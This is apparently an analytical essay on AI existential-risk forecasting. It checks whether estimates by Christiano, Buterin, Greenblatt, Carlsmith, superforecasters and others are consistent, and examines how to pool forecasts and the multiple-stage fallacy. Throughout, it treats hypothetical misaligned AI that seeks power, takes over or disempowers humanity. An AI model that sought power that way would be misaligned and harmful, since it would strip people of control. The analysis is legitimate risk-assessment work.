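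Christiano also gave some parts of his estimate more thought than others. He said that only the 15% for AI that humans build had much to do with his day job, and that he had considered the rest in passing. He didn't recommend deferring to the 15%, let alone the other parts, which make up two thirds of the headline figure.

In a discussion under the list, Christiano put the chance that AI built by humans takes over at about 50% if people make no effort to avoid it, compared with 15% all things considered. By the ceiling rule from the previous section, he can then give "no effort" a probability of at most 0.15 / 0.50 = 30%. That limit is easily satisfied, since he plainly expects some effort. Another commenter had given 95% or more for what sounded like the same condition, but further questioning showed that this figure assumed that whatever people try is insufficient, which comes close to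 assuming the catastrophe. The two had answered different questions, although Christiano thought that some real disagreement remained about how hard the problem is. He also doubted that "no effort" describes a fully coherent possibility.

### Christiano's figures in 2026

Christiano gave later estimates in the statement he published on joining the board in September 2026. He put the chance that a rapid acceleration of AI ends in a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He again said he has no model that produces precise or stable numbers.

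These two estimates are consistent. A steady 4% a year would come to 11.5% over three years, so the 15% implies a risk of nearly 6% in each of the second and third years. A rising risk fits his uncertainty about when AI research will be fully automated.

Christiano's newer 15% estimate is easy to confuse with his 15% estimate from 2023. The 2023 estimate has no calendar date and covers every AI system that humans might build before their own intellectual work becomes obsolete, while the newer one stops in September 2029. Someone could hold both estimates only if they thought nearly all the danger from such systems fell in those three years. Christiano doesn't need to hold both, because the newer statement presents his near-term view as something he "now" believes.

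Two months later, in *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked Christiano about the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity. Christiano said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", which became "about 10%" in the headline of Constantin's article. Christiano's own words are less precise and could fit even September's estimate of 4%, depending on how closeness is measured. The midpoint between 1% and 10% is 3.2% by ratio, which puts 4% nearer to 10%, but 5.5% by subtraction, which puts it nearer to 1%. Christiano had probably raised his estimate, since Constantin reports that hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month had affected his view, but it is unclear by how much.

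In the same interview, Christiano saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the risk of a takeover in that year can't be more than 33%. He put that risk at "significantly more than" 10%, which is consistent with the 33% limit. For example, if humans lost control in half of the cases where superintelligence was developed, the risk would be 17%.

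Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano as giving a 50% chance of disaster if the labs press ahead as fast as they can, with no date attached. This estimate is compatible with everything else Christiano said if it covers three years, but over one year it would exceed the ceiling by 17 points. The news story that applied it to "the next year or so" therefore introduced a contradiction that wasn't in Christiano's own statements.

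### Buterin's missing three points

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, discussed his estimates on the podcast *Doom Debates*. A listener who commented under Christiano's list reported that Buterin put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. These figures meet the basic requirement for consistency, since extinction is a kind of doom and 9 is less than 12. But together they imply at least a 9 / 12 = 75% chance that doom, if it happens, takes the form of extinction by 2050.

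The listener thought the 75% was far too high, because all the other bad futures, including extinction after 2050 and futures in which people survive without control, have to fit within the remaining three percentage points. The listener divided Christiano's 20% for most humans dying by his 46% for an irreversibly damaged future, which gives 43%. Since the 20% includes outcomes in which some people survive, and powerful AI might not arrive until the 2040s, the listener guessed that Christiano's equivalent of the 75% was below 30%. The listener's own estimates were 10% for extinction by 2050 and 60% for doom, a ratio of 17%.

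That comparison is less fair than it looks, because Christiano's 46% includes wars, dystopias and unwise commitments during a period of rapid change, and he doesn't regard all of them as caused by AI. If Buterin meant something narrower by "doom", the closer comparison is with takeover alone, where Christiano's list gives at least an 11 / 22 = 50% chance of most humans dying. That is still lower than 75%, but it isn't unusual for two people to disagree by this much.

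If Buterin accepted the objection, he could change either number. If he kept his 9% for extinction by 2050, a ratio of 43% would raise his doom estimate from 12% to 21%, and a ratio of 30% would raise it to 30%. If he kept the 12%, the same ratios would lower his estimate of extinction by 2050 to about 5% or 4%. The listener expected him to raise the doom estimate, which would make him much more worried about AI overall without changing his view of the next few decades.

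Someone could also defend the 75%. A person who expects superintelligence soon, and thinks an AI with no use for people would kill them quickly, should expect most doom to arrive before 2050. But this requires being fairly confident about how things would go wrong. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay about whether worried employees should leave AI companies, Buterin calls anyone with "more than medium confidence" about where AI is heading "totally crazy".

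### Takeover in ten years, extinction in three hundred

In 2026 a forum user asked Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, for his probability of human extinction within ten years. Shlegeris answered that AI takeover in that period was "like 35%", and that he mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's essay *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* about what would happen afterward. Greenblatt writes there that extinction is about 25% likely if misaligned AI takes over.

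Greenblatt counts an extinction if the takeover causes it within 300 years. Multiplying the two estimates (0.35 × 0.25) therefore gives an 8.75% chance that AI takes over in the next ten years and that humanity dies out as a result within that window. This doesn't directly answer the forum user, because the extinction could come long after the ten years.

The product is only an upper limit on the probability of extinction through takeover within ten years, which is what the user asked about, because people could die out after the ten years end. A takeover in the ninth year, for example, leaves one year for everyone to die. If half of the extinctions happened within the ten years, the answer would be about 4.4%, and if a tenth did, it would be about 0.9%. The product is also a lower limit on the probability that AI takeover ever causes extinction, because it excludes takeovers after the first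 ten years.

Greenblatt also expects around 50% of the people now alive to die if AI takes over. He counts everyone as dead in the 25% of cases that end in extinction, plus about 35% of people in the other 75%, which gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 51%. But an extinction 200 years after the takeover wouldn't kill people now alive unless technology had greatly extended their lives, so the calculation makes most sense if he expects extinction fairly soon after a takeover. The forum user who had questioned Shlegeris later asked Greenblatt what period the 50% covers.

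A second mismatch is that the 25% applies to takeovers in general, while Shlegeris's 35% applies to early ones. Greenblatt thinks less powerful AIs would be more likely to kill large numbers of people, because it would be harder for them to ensure they won without doing so. If the AIs that could take over in the next ten years are weaker than later ones, 25% may be too low for early takeovers.

The 25% has its own breakdown, by cause of death:

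| Cause | Chance of extinction, given takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion by the AIs, which could boil the oceans | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction |

These figures add up to about 23% (15 + 4 + 4.25) if the last one is applied to the remaining 85% of cases. Treating the causes as independent gives 22.5%. Greenblatt's "around 25%" is a fair rounding of either, particularly in what he calls "pretty low-effort notes".

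The largest entry depends on whether an AI would care enough about people to spare them. Greenblatt argues that keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so a very small motivation might be enough. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motivation at 85%, and the chance that this fails to help at 20%. The chance that the motivation exists and is sufficient is then 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, or "around 70%". The possibility that the AI has a larger motivation or no wish to expand improves the odds a little more, and he ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people. Extinction accounts for 15 of those 25 percentage points.

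A commenter disputed the 20%, arguing that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys peaches every time, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. An AI could likewise prefer a living Earth to a dead one and still never give up a galaxy for it. Greenblatt replied that by a small motivation he meant a willingness to make small sacrifices in practice, and that people show this kind of caring all the time. If the commenter is right and a small motivation fails 80% of the time, the 68% drops to 17%, although an AI that cared a great deal might still spare people. Another reader, who expected a takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, put expected fatalities at about 89%. Greenblatt's figures fit together well, but the total depends heavily on how often a small motivation fails, which nobody knows how to measure.

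### One risk for each level of political will

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of an AI takeover under five plans, which differ in how much effort goes into preventing it. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff, and the risk is 7%. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work, while Plan C relies on a leading company using its lead of two to nine months. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company works with little support and limited computing power. Plan E involves almost no effort, and the risk is 75%.

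Exactly one of these levels will turn out to be the real one, so the headline estimate must be between 7% and 75%. That range is wide enough to include the estimates of most people who worry about AI.

An overall risk estimate limits how likely each plan can be. Suppose someone accepts Greenblatt's risk estimates of 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, and puts the overall risk over the same period at 35%. Even if every other level were as safe as Plan A, the chance of Plan E could be at most (35 − 7) / (75 − 7) = 41%. Plan A can't be more than 59% likely, or the total would be below 35% even if every other level were as dangerous as Plan E. Two people with identical views about the technology could publish overall estimates of 15% and 60% just because they disagree about politics. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D.

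### Breakdowns with something left over

A commenter under Christiano's list gave 24% for takeover, 31% for doom, 36% for a fine outcome and 33% for "???", the chance that what happens doesn't fit any of the commenter's categories. Takeover is part of doom, so only the other three numbers need to add up to 100%, which they do.

The results follow from the commenter's inputs. The commenter gave misuse a 10% chance of being existentially bad and thought it 60% likely that people would solve alignment before AI took over. Applying these in order to the 67% of futures that fit the categories gives 6.7% for misuse, 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 24% for takeover and 36% for a fine outcome. The commenter also guessed that many people would live reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers, and put the chance of everyone dying at 15–20%. Half of the takeovers plus all of the misuse comes to about 19%,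 near the top of that range.

The 31% is a minimum, because some of the unknown third may also be doom, and the total could be as high as 64%. If the unknown futures went wrong as often as the others, the total would be 0.31 / 0.67 = 46%, the same as Christiano's. Listing the two forecasters at 31% and 46% in a table would therefore show a disagreement that may not exist.

The best-known breakdown covers more than AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and a 1 in 10 chance of one from unaligned AI. That leaves 1/6 − 1/10 = 1/15, or nearly 7%, for causes other than unaligned AI.

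Ord gives 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks of human origin and 1 in 50 for other human risks. These four add up to 18.7%, or 17.6% if they are treated as independent, but his total is 16.7%. Ord warns readers that the numbers don't quite add up, partly because making them do so would suggest a precision they lack, and he thinks each could be wrong by a factor of three. The 1 in 10 also covers only AI that escapes its makers' intentions. A pandemic that terrorists engineered with an obedient AI would presumably count under pandemics, so Ord's figure for all catastrophes in which AI plays a part could be higher than the usually quoted 1 in 10.

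## Does multiplying the steps of Carlsmith's argument give the risk people state?

Christiano and Ord reach their totals mostly by adding. The best-known breakdown that multiplies is Joseph Carlsmith's chain of six conditions, which he calls premises. His figures in Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiply to the 5% he stated. A year later he raised his overall estimate above 10% without changing the figures for the premises. A group of superforecasters who answered the same questions gave figures that multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. This difference doesn't prove that any of them was inconsistent.

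### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about "APS systems", meaning AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans, and it has a fairly accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. Each premise must come true by 2070 and is conditional on all the premises before it.

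| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
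| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith also restated the argument with three premises to see whether the number of steps affected the answer. He gave 65% for APS systems being feasible, 35% for the alignment problem being hard in the sense of the original third premise, and 20% for an existential catastrophe if both hold. The product is 4.6%. Any future that meets the six premises also meets the three, so the short version should be at least as likely as the long one, but its probability is half a percentage point lower. Strictly, this violates the rules of probability, but raising the 20% to 23% would fix it, and Carlsmith rounds his figures to the nearest 5%.

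Carlsmith's 35% estimate doesn't assume strong incentives, so it must be a weighted average of the risk with them and the risk without them. He puts the risk with strong incentives at 40% and the probability of those incentives at 80%. The risk without them must therefore be 15%, because 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35. This lower figure fits his explanation that without strong incentives, misaligned systems would less often look attractive enough to use.

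### Why the product is a lower bound

Power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith's examples include people building APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, and dangerous systems that don't meet the APS definition. He would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for such cases, which makes his total 6–7%. One or two points spread over the 95% of futures in which at least one premise is false is a risk of only 1–2% in those futures, which fits his remark that he would feel a lot less worried if he learned that a premise was false.

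Even the higher total covers only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI seeking power. Carlsmith leaves out people using AI to seize power and misaligned AI that causes a catastrophe without seeking power. An overall estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe should therefore be higher.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 was above 10%, but he didn't revise the probabilities of his premises to match. Readers who multiply them still get 5.1% and can't tell from the report which step he had changed his mind about.

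To match a headline estimate above 10%, the product would have to nearly double from 5.1%. Raising either the first or the fourth premise to 100% would only bring it to 7.9%. Raising one of the two 40% premises to 78% would be enough, as would raising both to 56%. If none of the premises' probabilities changed, at least five percentage points would have to come from futures in which one of the premises is false, to which Carlsmith had previously assigned one or two. A lower bound of 5.1% is consistent with a headline above 10%, but attributing the difference to those futures would make little sense of his remark about feeling a lot less worried.

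In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith wrote that he had come to put less weight on his gut feeling, which was more sceptical about doom than his explicit reasoning. That may help explain why his estimate rose, but it doesn't supply new figures for the six steps. The rise also doesn't make his 2021 estimate inconsistent, because under the ceiling rule he could have given up to a 50% chance at the time that his estimate would one day reach 10%.

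Carlsmith was very uncertain about his estimate. When he entered low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### What the reviewers' figures multiply to

*Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* lists the probabilities that a dozen reviewers of the draft gave. Nine of them answered all six questions and stated an overall risk. For eight of the nine, the product of the six answers is within one percentage point of the stated risk. The philosopher Christian Tarsney's answers, for example, multiply to 3.5%, the same figure he stated. As with Christiano's list, an exact match may only mean that the person multiplied the answers to get the overall risk.

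Daniel Kokotajlo is the exception. His premises multiply to 44%, but he stated 65%. The two figures are consistent because the product is a lower bound, but together they imply a 38% risk in futures where at least one premise fails. He worried that splitting an argument into many stages makes the answer too low, a concern the next section examines. The forecaster Eli Lifland accounted for other routes to catastrophe separately. His premises multiply to 30%, which matches the figure he stated for this argument, and he gave 35–40% for an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way.

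The reviewers disagreed enormously. The philosopher David Thorstad's product was about 0.00002%, because he gave 0.1% for the third premise and 0.5% for the fifth. Nate Soares multiplied a shorter chain of 85%, 95% and 95% to get 77%, which he gave as a minimum. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reported in the *Alignment Newsletter* that he chose his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. Nearly all of these people were consistent despite their disagreement.

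### The superforecasters' two totals

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, gave the forecasting company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract for a larger review. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). First, 21 superforecasters answered alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where these and other superforecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers. It reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023. Each published group figure is the median of everyone's last answer to that question. The overall risk was a separate question with its own median.

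| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.9%** | **0.2%** |
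| **Stated overall** | **about 5%** | **0.3%** | **1%** |

The May 2023 figures would contradict each other if one person had given them all. The first five multiply to a 0.5% chance of disempowerment, and a catastrophe that consists of disempowerment can't be twice as likely as disempowerment. Rounding to whole percentages doesn't explain the gap, because the largest product that rounding allows is 0.24%, and the smallest figure that rounds to 1% is 0.5%.

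Between rounds, the product of the medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%. A single person who made both changes would have become more worried about the outcome while judging the steps leading to it less likely. The group's membership also changed between rounds, but a simpler cause could put the product above the overall estimate in one round and below it in the other.

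### Why medians don't multiply

Imagine three forecasters who each judge a two-step chain and multiply correctly:

| Forecaster | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Ben | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Cleo | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| **Median** | **20%** | **20%** | **18%** |

The median for each of the two steps is 20%. These medians multiply to 4%, but the median of the three forecasters' products is 18%, which is 4.5 times as high. The group's published figures would therefore look inconsistent even though each forecaster is consistent. The superforecasters' 1% is about five times the product of their figures for the steps.

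Multiplying medians can also give too high a result. If Cleo gives 90% for both steps, the median for each step becomes 90% and the two multiply to 81%, although the median of the three people's products is still 18%. Ana and Ben each see one serious obstacle, but at different steps. Since only one of the three people objects at each step, taking the median of each step discards both objections.

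The superforecasters' first-round answers follow this second pattern. One gave 100% for alignment being much harder and 0.001% for high-impact failures. Another gave 5% for alignment being much harder and 60% for high-impact failures. Both thought the whole chain very unlikely, but because of different steps, and the medians of 50% and 30% don't reflect either low estimate.

In the first round, 18 forecasters gave a probability for all six premises and for the overall risk. For 13 of them, the product of the six premises matches the stated risk after rounding. The median of the 18 products is about 0.2%, close to the median stated risk of 0.3%. Multiplying the group's median for each premise instead gives 0.9%, so most of that round's mismatch comes from the way the spreadsheet combines the answers.

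Of the five forecasters whose stated risk doesn't match the product of their premises, one gave two sets of forecasts, for different definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them. Three stated more risk than their premises imply. In the most extreme case, the premises multiply to 0.007% and the stated risk is 5%. These figures are consistent if the 5% includes catastrophes outside Carlsmith's argument, but then almost all of this forecaster's risk lies outside it. If the 5% is the probability that all six premises hold, the figures contradict each other. The fifth forecaster's premises multiply to 16%, but the stated risk is 12%, which is a contradiction on either reading. Lowering this forecaster's probability for disempowerment from 20% to 15% would remove it.

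The individual answers behind the May 2023 medians aren't public, so nobody can repeat the check for the 1%. A group of consistent people could have produced the published figures. Some respondents may also have counted catastrophes that break a premise, or rounded a very small number up to 1%. Whatever the cause, 1% is the better figure to quote because it is the median of people's direct estimates of the total risk. The 0.2% is the product of six medians that may come from six different people, so it may not reflect anyone's actual view.

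The premises still show where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed. The group was more worried than he was on the first three, with a product of 42% against his 21%, but less worried on the last three, with a product of 0.5% against his 25%. Part of that gap concerns values. Carlsmith considers it largely a philosophical question whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and he was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% on that premise with his 95% would raise their product for all six premises from 0.2% to 0.5%.

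### AGI by 2070 and catastrophe by 2200

The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by 2070. Assuming it does, they gave a 6% chance that by 2200 humanity will go extinct, or have its potential drastically curtailed, because it loses control of AGI. Multiplying the two gives 0.40 × 0.06 = 2.4%.

The 2.4% doesn't conflict with the 1%, because it allows another 130 years for the catastrophe and doesn't require Carlsmith's six premises. If every catastrophe in the 1% involves AGI, the risk by 2070, given AGI by then, is 0.01 / 0.40 = 2.5%, which leaves 3.5 of the 6 percentage points for the years from 2070 to 2200. That split is reasonable, especially if AGI arrives only in the 2060s in many of these futures. The product of the premises, 0.2%, would also fit, with 0.5 points before 2070 and 5.5 after. We therefore can't tell from the side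 questions which of the two totals is right. Their answers are also group medians, so multiplying them gives only a rough guide.

The 2.4% figure also leaves out futures in which AGI arrives after 2070, so it is not the group's total risk from AGI by 2200. The group thought there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2100.

The group's estimates of 40% for AGI by 2070 and 80% for APS systems by 2070 are harder to reconcile. Carlsmith notes that they are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but he questions whether the difference justifies so large a gap. An APS system has to beat the best humans at only some powerful tasks. The APS premise is also about whether building such a system will be possible and affordable, while the AGI question is about whether AGI will exist. If every AGI would count as an APS system, the estimates imply that AGI doesn't exist by 2070 in at least half of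 the futures where APS systems are feasible by then.

### Bates's simulation

Some analysts think the total should reflect how uncertain each step is, as well as its central value. Alex Bates, a health economist who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, applied this idea to a version of Carlsmith's argument in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022). Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. The survey assumed that AGI will be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude AI that people deliberately task with catastrophic actions, so its results shouldn't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5%.

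Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humans see no sign of aliens. A computer randomly picks one respondent's answer to the first step, another's to the second, and so on through the six steps, then multiplies the answers. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. About 51% of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The headline result, the geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6%.

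Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. To find the geometric mean of the odds for n estimates, multiply the n odds together, take the nth root and turn the result back into a probability. An arithmetic mean simply adds the probabilities and divides by n. The choice makes an enormous difference to what the 42 respondents seem to believe:

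| How the answers are combined | Risk, given AGI |
|---|---|
| Average the direct answers about the total | 23.2% |
| Average each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply random draws, then take the arithmetic mean | about 9.7% |
| Multiply random draws, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |

Bates attributes the low result to the effect of extreme answers on a chain of multiplied steps. One very low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can make up for it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. For example, four steps of 60% and one of 10% give a risk of about 1%. Low products are therefore common, and a few very high ones balance them.

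That mechanism is real, but it doesn't lower the arithmetic mean, because when the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, apart from sampling error. The estimate fell from 18.7% to 9.7% because Bates had averaged the answers for each step with the geometric mean of the odds, which is higher than the arithmetic mean when answers cluster near 100%. For 99% and 60%, it gives 92%, while the arithmetic mean is 79.5%. When answers cluster near zero, the same method gives a lower average than the arithmetic mean, which is how 9.7% becomes 1.6%.

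### Is a risk of either 3% or 33% an 18% risk?

A forum commenter objected that probabilities of probabilities reduce to a single probability. If a coin toss decides whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, the overall risk is 18%. This is the law of total probability again, with the two sides of the coin as the partition. The law also sets a minimum for Bates's total. If 5% of the simulated worlds have a risk of at least 50%, they contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, which is more than 1.6%.

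Bates replied with a two-step chain in which each step is equally likely to have a probability of 3% or 33%. The four possible products are 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.9%. Their arithmetic mean is 3.2%, and the geometric mean of their odds is about 1%. The risk is below 1% in three of the four cases, and Bates thinks people should know that, because the best plan for a low-risk world differs from the best plan for a high-risk one.

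Bates also compared the situation to buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. A builder tells the owner that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% risk and all others have a 1% risk. Finding out who did the wiring is now more useful to the owner than insuring against a 10% risk. Bates conceded that there was an argument for the arithmetic mean, but cared more about the spread of the results than about either average.

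Both sides have a point. The spread matters to someone who can investigate before acting, but the commenter is right about a bet made today. In the two-step example, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe would sell for $1, based on the geometric mean. Someone who sold tickets at that price would lose more than $2 per ticket on average.

The house analogy has a weakness. Whether Smith did the wiring is a fact the owner can check, but the simulated worlds are combinations of different people's opinions, and it isn't clear what fact would make one of them the real one. Another commenter showed how arbitrary such a spread can be. Someone with a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball from an urn could describe it as an even chance of a 9.9% or a 10.1% risk, as an even chance of a 1% or a 19% risk, or as a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. All three average to 10%.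 So although 51% of the simulated forecasts fall below 3%, this doesn't establish a 51% chance that the world is that safe.

Another problem is that mixing answers from different people can make the average too low. Suppose an optimist gives 10% for each of two steps and a pessimist gives 90% for each. Their products are 1% and 81%, with an arithmetic mean of 41%. Random mixing adds two combinations that neither of them believes, both at 9%, and the mean falls to 25%. Bates acknowledged that the method doesn't work when the steps are correlated. It would be better to multiply each person's answers first and then pool the results, as a commenter proposed. The direct answers, which averaged 23.2%, come closest to that.

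### Which average to use

The dispute over Bates's 1.6% is part of a wider disagreement about how to pool forecasts. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, taking the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean of the probabilities instead, which is 5.5%.

The arithmetic mean is clearly right when exactly one of the estimates is correct and nobody knows which, or when the estimates come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions. It is also hard to avoid in decisions about rare, high-stakes outcomes. In an example from the forum debate, one option is certain to be worth 10, and the other has a small chance of being worth 500. One expert puts that chance at 10% and another at 0.1%. The risky option is worth about 25 if we use the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities, which makes it better than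 the certain one. It is worth only about 5 if we use the geometric mean of the odds, which makes it worse.

Supporters of the geometric mean of the odds are thinking of a different case, where several people hold different evidence and none of them is simply right. They cite two large comparisons on real forecasting questions in which it was more accurate than both the arithmetic mean and the median. It also gives the same result whether people pool their estimates before or after an update, as long as everyone updates on the same evidence to the same degree.

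When forecasts are combined with the geometric mean of odds, a single forecaster who says 0% makes the group's estimate 0%, however many others disagree. Bates had to change every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, so an answer of 99.9% counted as more certain than one of 100%. The arithmetic mean is instead pulled up by high answers. If one person in ten says 100%, it is at least 10%. Among the 18 superforecasters with complete first-round answers, the median stated risk is about 0.3% and the arithmetic mean is 2.6%, nearly all of it from five people. The geometric mean of their odds is zero because one of them is listed at 0.0%.

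Another advantage of the arithmetic mean for checking consistency is that the averaged probabilities still add up to 100%. Suppose two people divide the future into extinction, survival without control, and a good outcome. One gives 1%, 9% and 90%, and the other gives 50%, 40% and 10%. The arithmetic means are 25.5%, 24.5% and 50%, which add up to 100%. The geometric means of the odds are equivalent to probabilities of about 9%, 20% and 50%, which add up to only 80%. An analyst can scale these up to 100%, but the answer then depends on how the outcomes were divided.

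Even with arithmetic means, multiplying a group's average conditional probabilities doesn't generally give the average of its members' products. Ana, Ben and Cleo's original answers average 43% for each step, and 0.43 × 0.43 is about 19%, but their individual products average 13%. An analyst can avoid this mismatch by averaging the probabilities of reaching each point in the chain, then calculating the conditional probabilities from those averages. The group's averages are then 43% for the first step and 13% for both, so the probability of the second step given the first is 0.133 / 0.433 = 31%. If Good Judgment had pooled the superforecasters' answers this way, the six published premises would have multiplied exactly to the published chance that all six hold.

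## Does splitting the question push the answer up or down?

Splitting the question can push the answer up or down. Suppose someone answers 50% to each of four independent questions about AI. The risk of catastrophe is 6% if it requires all four answers to be yes, and 94% if any one yes is enough. People who are unsure tend to give answers near 50%, so how an analyst splits the question can affect the total more than the respondent's beliefs about AI do.

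### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way of making almost anything look unlikely. An analyst lists stages that must all happen, gives each a probability and multiplies them to get a small number. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

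Yudkowsky attributes low totals to three errors, one of which is that people avoid extreme probabilities. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to only 35%, although each step sounds nearly certain. For the total to reach 90%, the steps would have to average 99%, and people who have read about the dangers of overconfidence are especially reluctant to give such figures. A motivated sceptic can lower the total further by listing more steps.

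People also adjust their estimates of later steps too little when they assume the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a catastrophe takes six steps, and there is a 20% chance that AI is extremely hard to align. If it is, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 40% chance. Each step on its own is then 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 50% likely, and six steps at 50% multiply to 1.6%. But each step that happens is evidence that alignment is hard, so the correct conditional probabilities rise from 50% for the first step to 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. They multiply to 11%, seven times as much. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know they should update in this way adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it.

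The last error is to treat optional steps as required. If there are several ways to reach a stage, a chain that lists only one leaves out part of the risk. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's forecast.

The Trump example is weaker evidence than it looks. An event with a 25% chance still happens one time in four. Replacing Silver's 25% for the last two stages with the markets' 74% would also have raised the original forecast only from 1.6% to 4.6%. The reference page *multiple stage fallacy* says a low figure in 2015 might have been reasonable, but also quotes Yudkowsky calling the approach "a doomed methodology".

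Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death can one day be revived. Kaufman replied that all the probabilities were conditional, and that the alternative routes people had suggested seemed much less likely. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he adds that two examples are too few to show whether the approach helps or hurts. He says it does pretty well for businesses, which routinely use it to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but a business can check its estimates against thousands of customers, and nobody can do that for the steps to an AI catastrophe.

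A commenter found a more specific problem with the cryonics estimate. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also improve the chances of revival. It is very hard to account for this kind of dependence across some 30 separate probabilities.

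The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The multiplication is always valid, so any error must be in the inputs. Either a stage wasn't necessary, or a later probability ignores what we would have learned from the earlier stages. Byrnes complains that people use the name of the fallacy without looking for the actual mistake. A critic should be able to identify which figure is too low and explain why.

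### Carlsmith's defence of his chain

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He observes that Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, and worries that the number of steps produced it.

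Carlsmith's own figures count against the idea that adding premises lowers the total, since his three-premise version gave about the same total as his six-premise one. The typical probability he gave a premise (the geometric mean) was 61% in the long version and 36% in the short one, so he wasn't making the mistake of giving similar answers however he split the question. This isn't conclusive, because he may have had the first total in mind when he chose the other figures. Soares got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He took the gap as a sign that he was making the same mistake himself, though the longer version should come out a little lower anyway.

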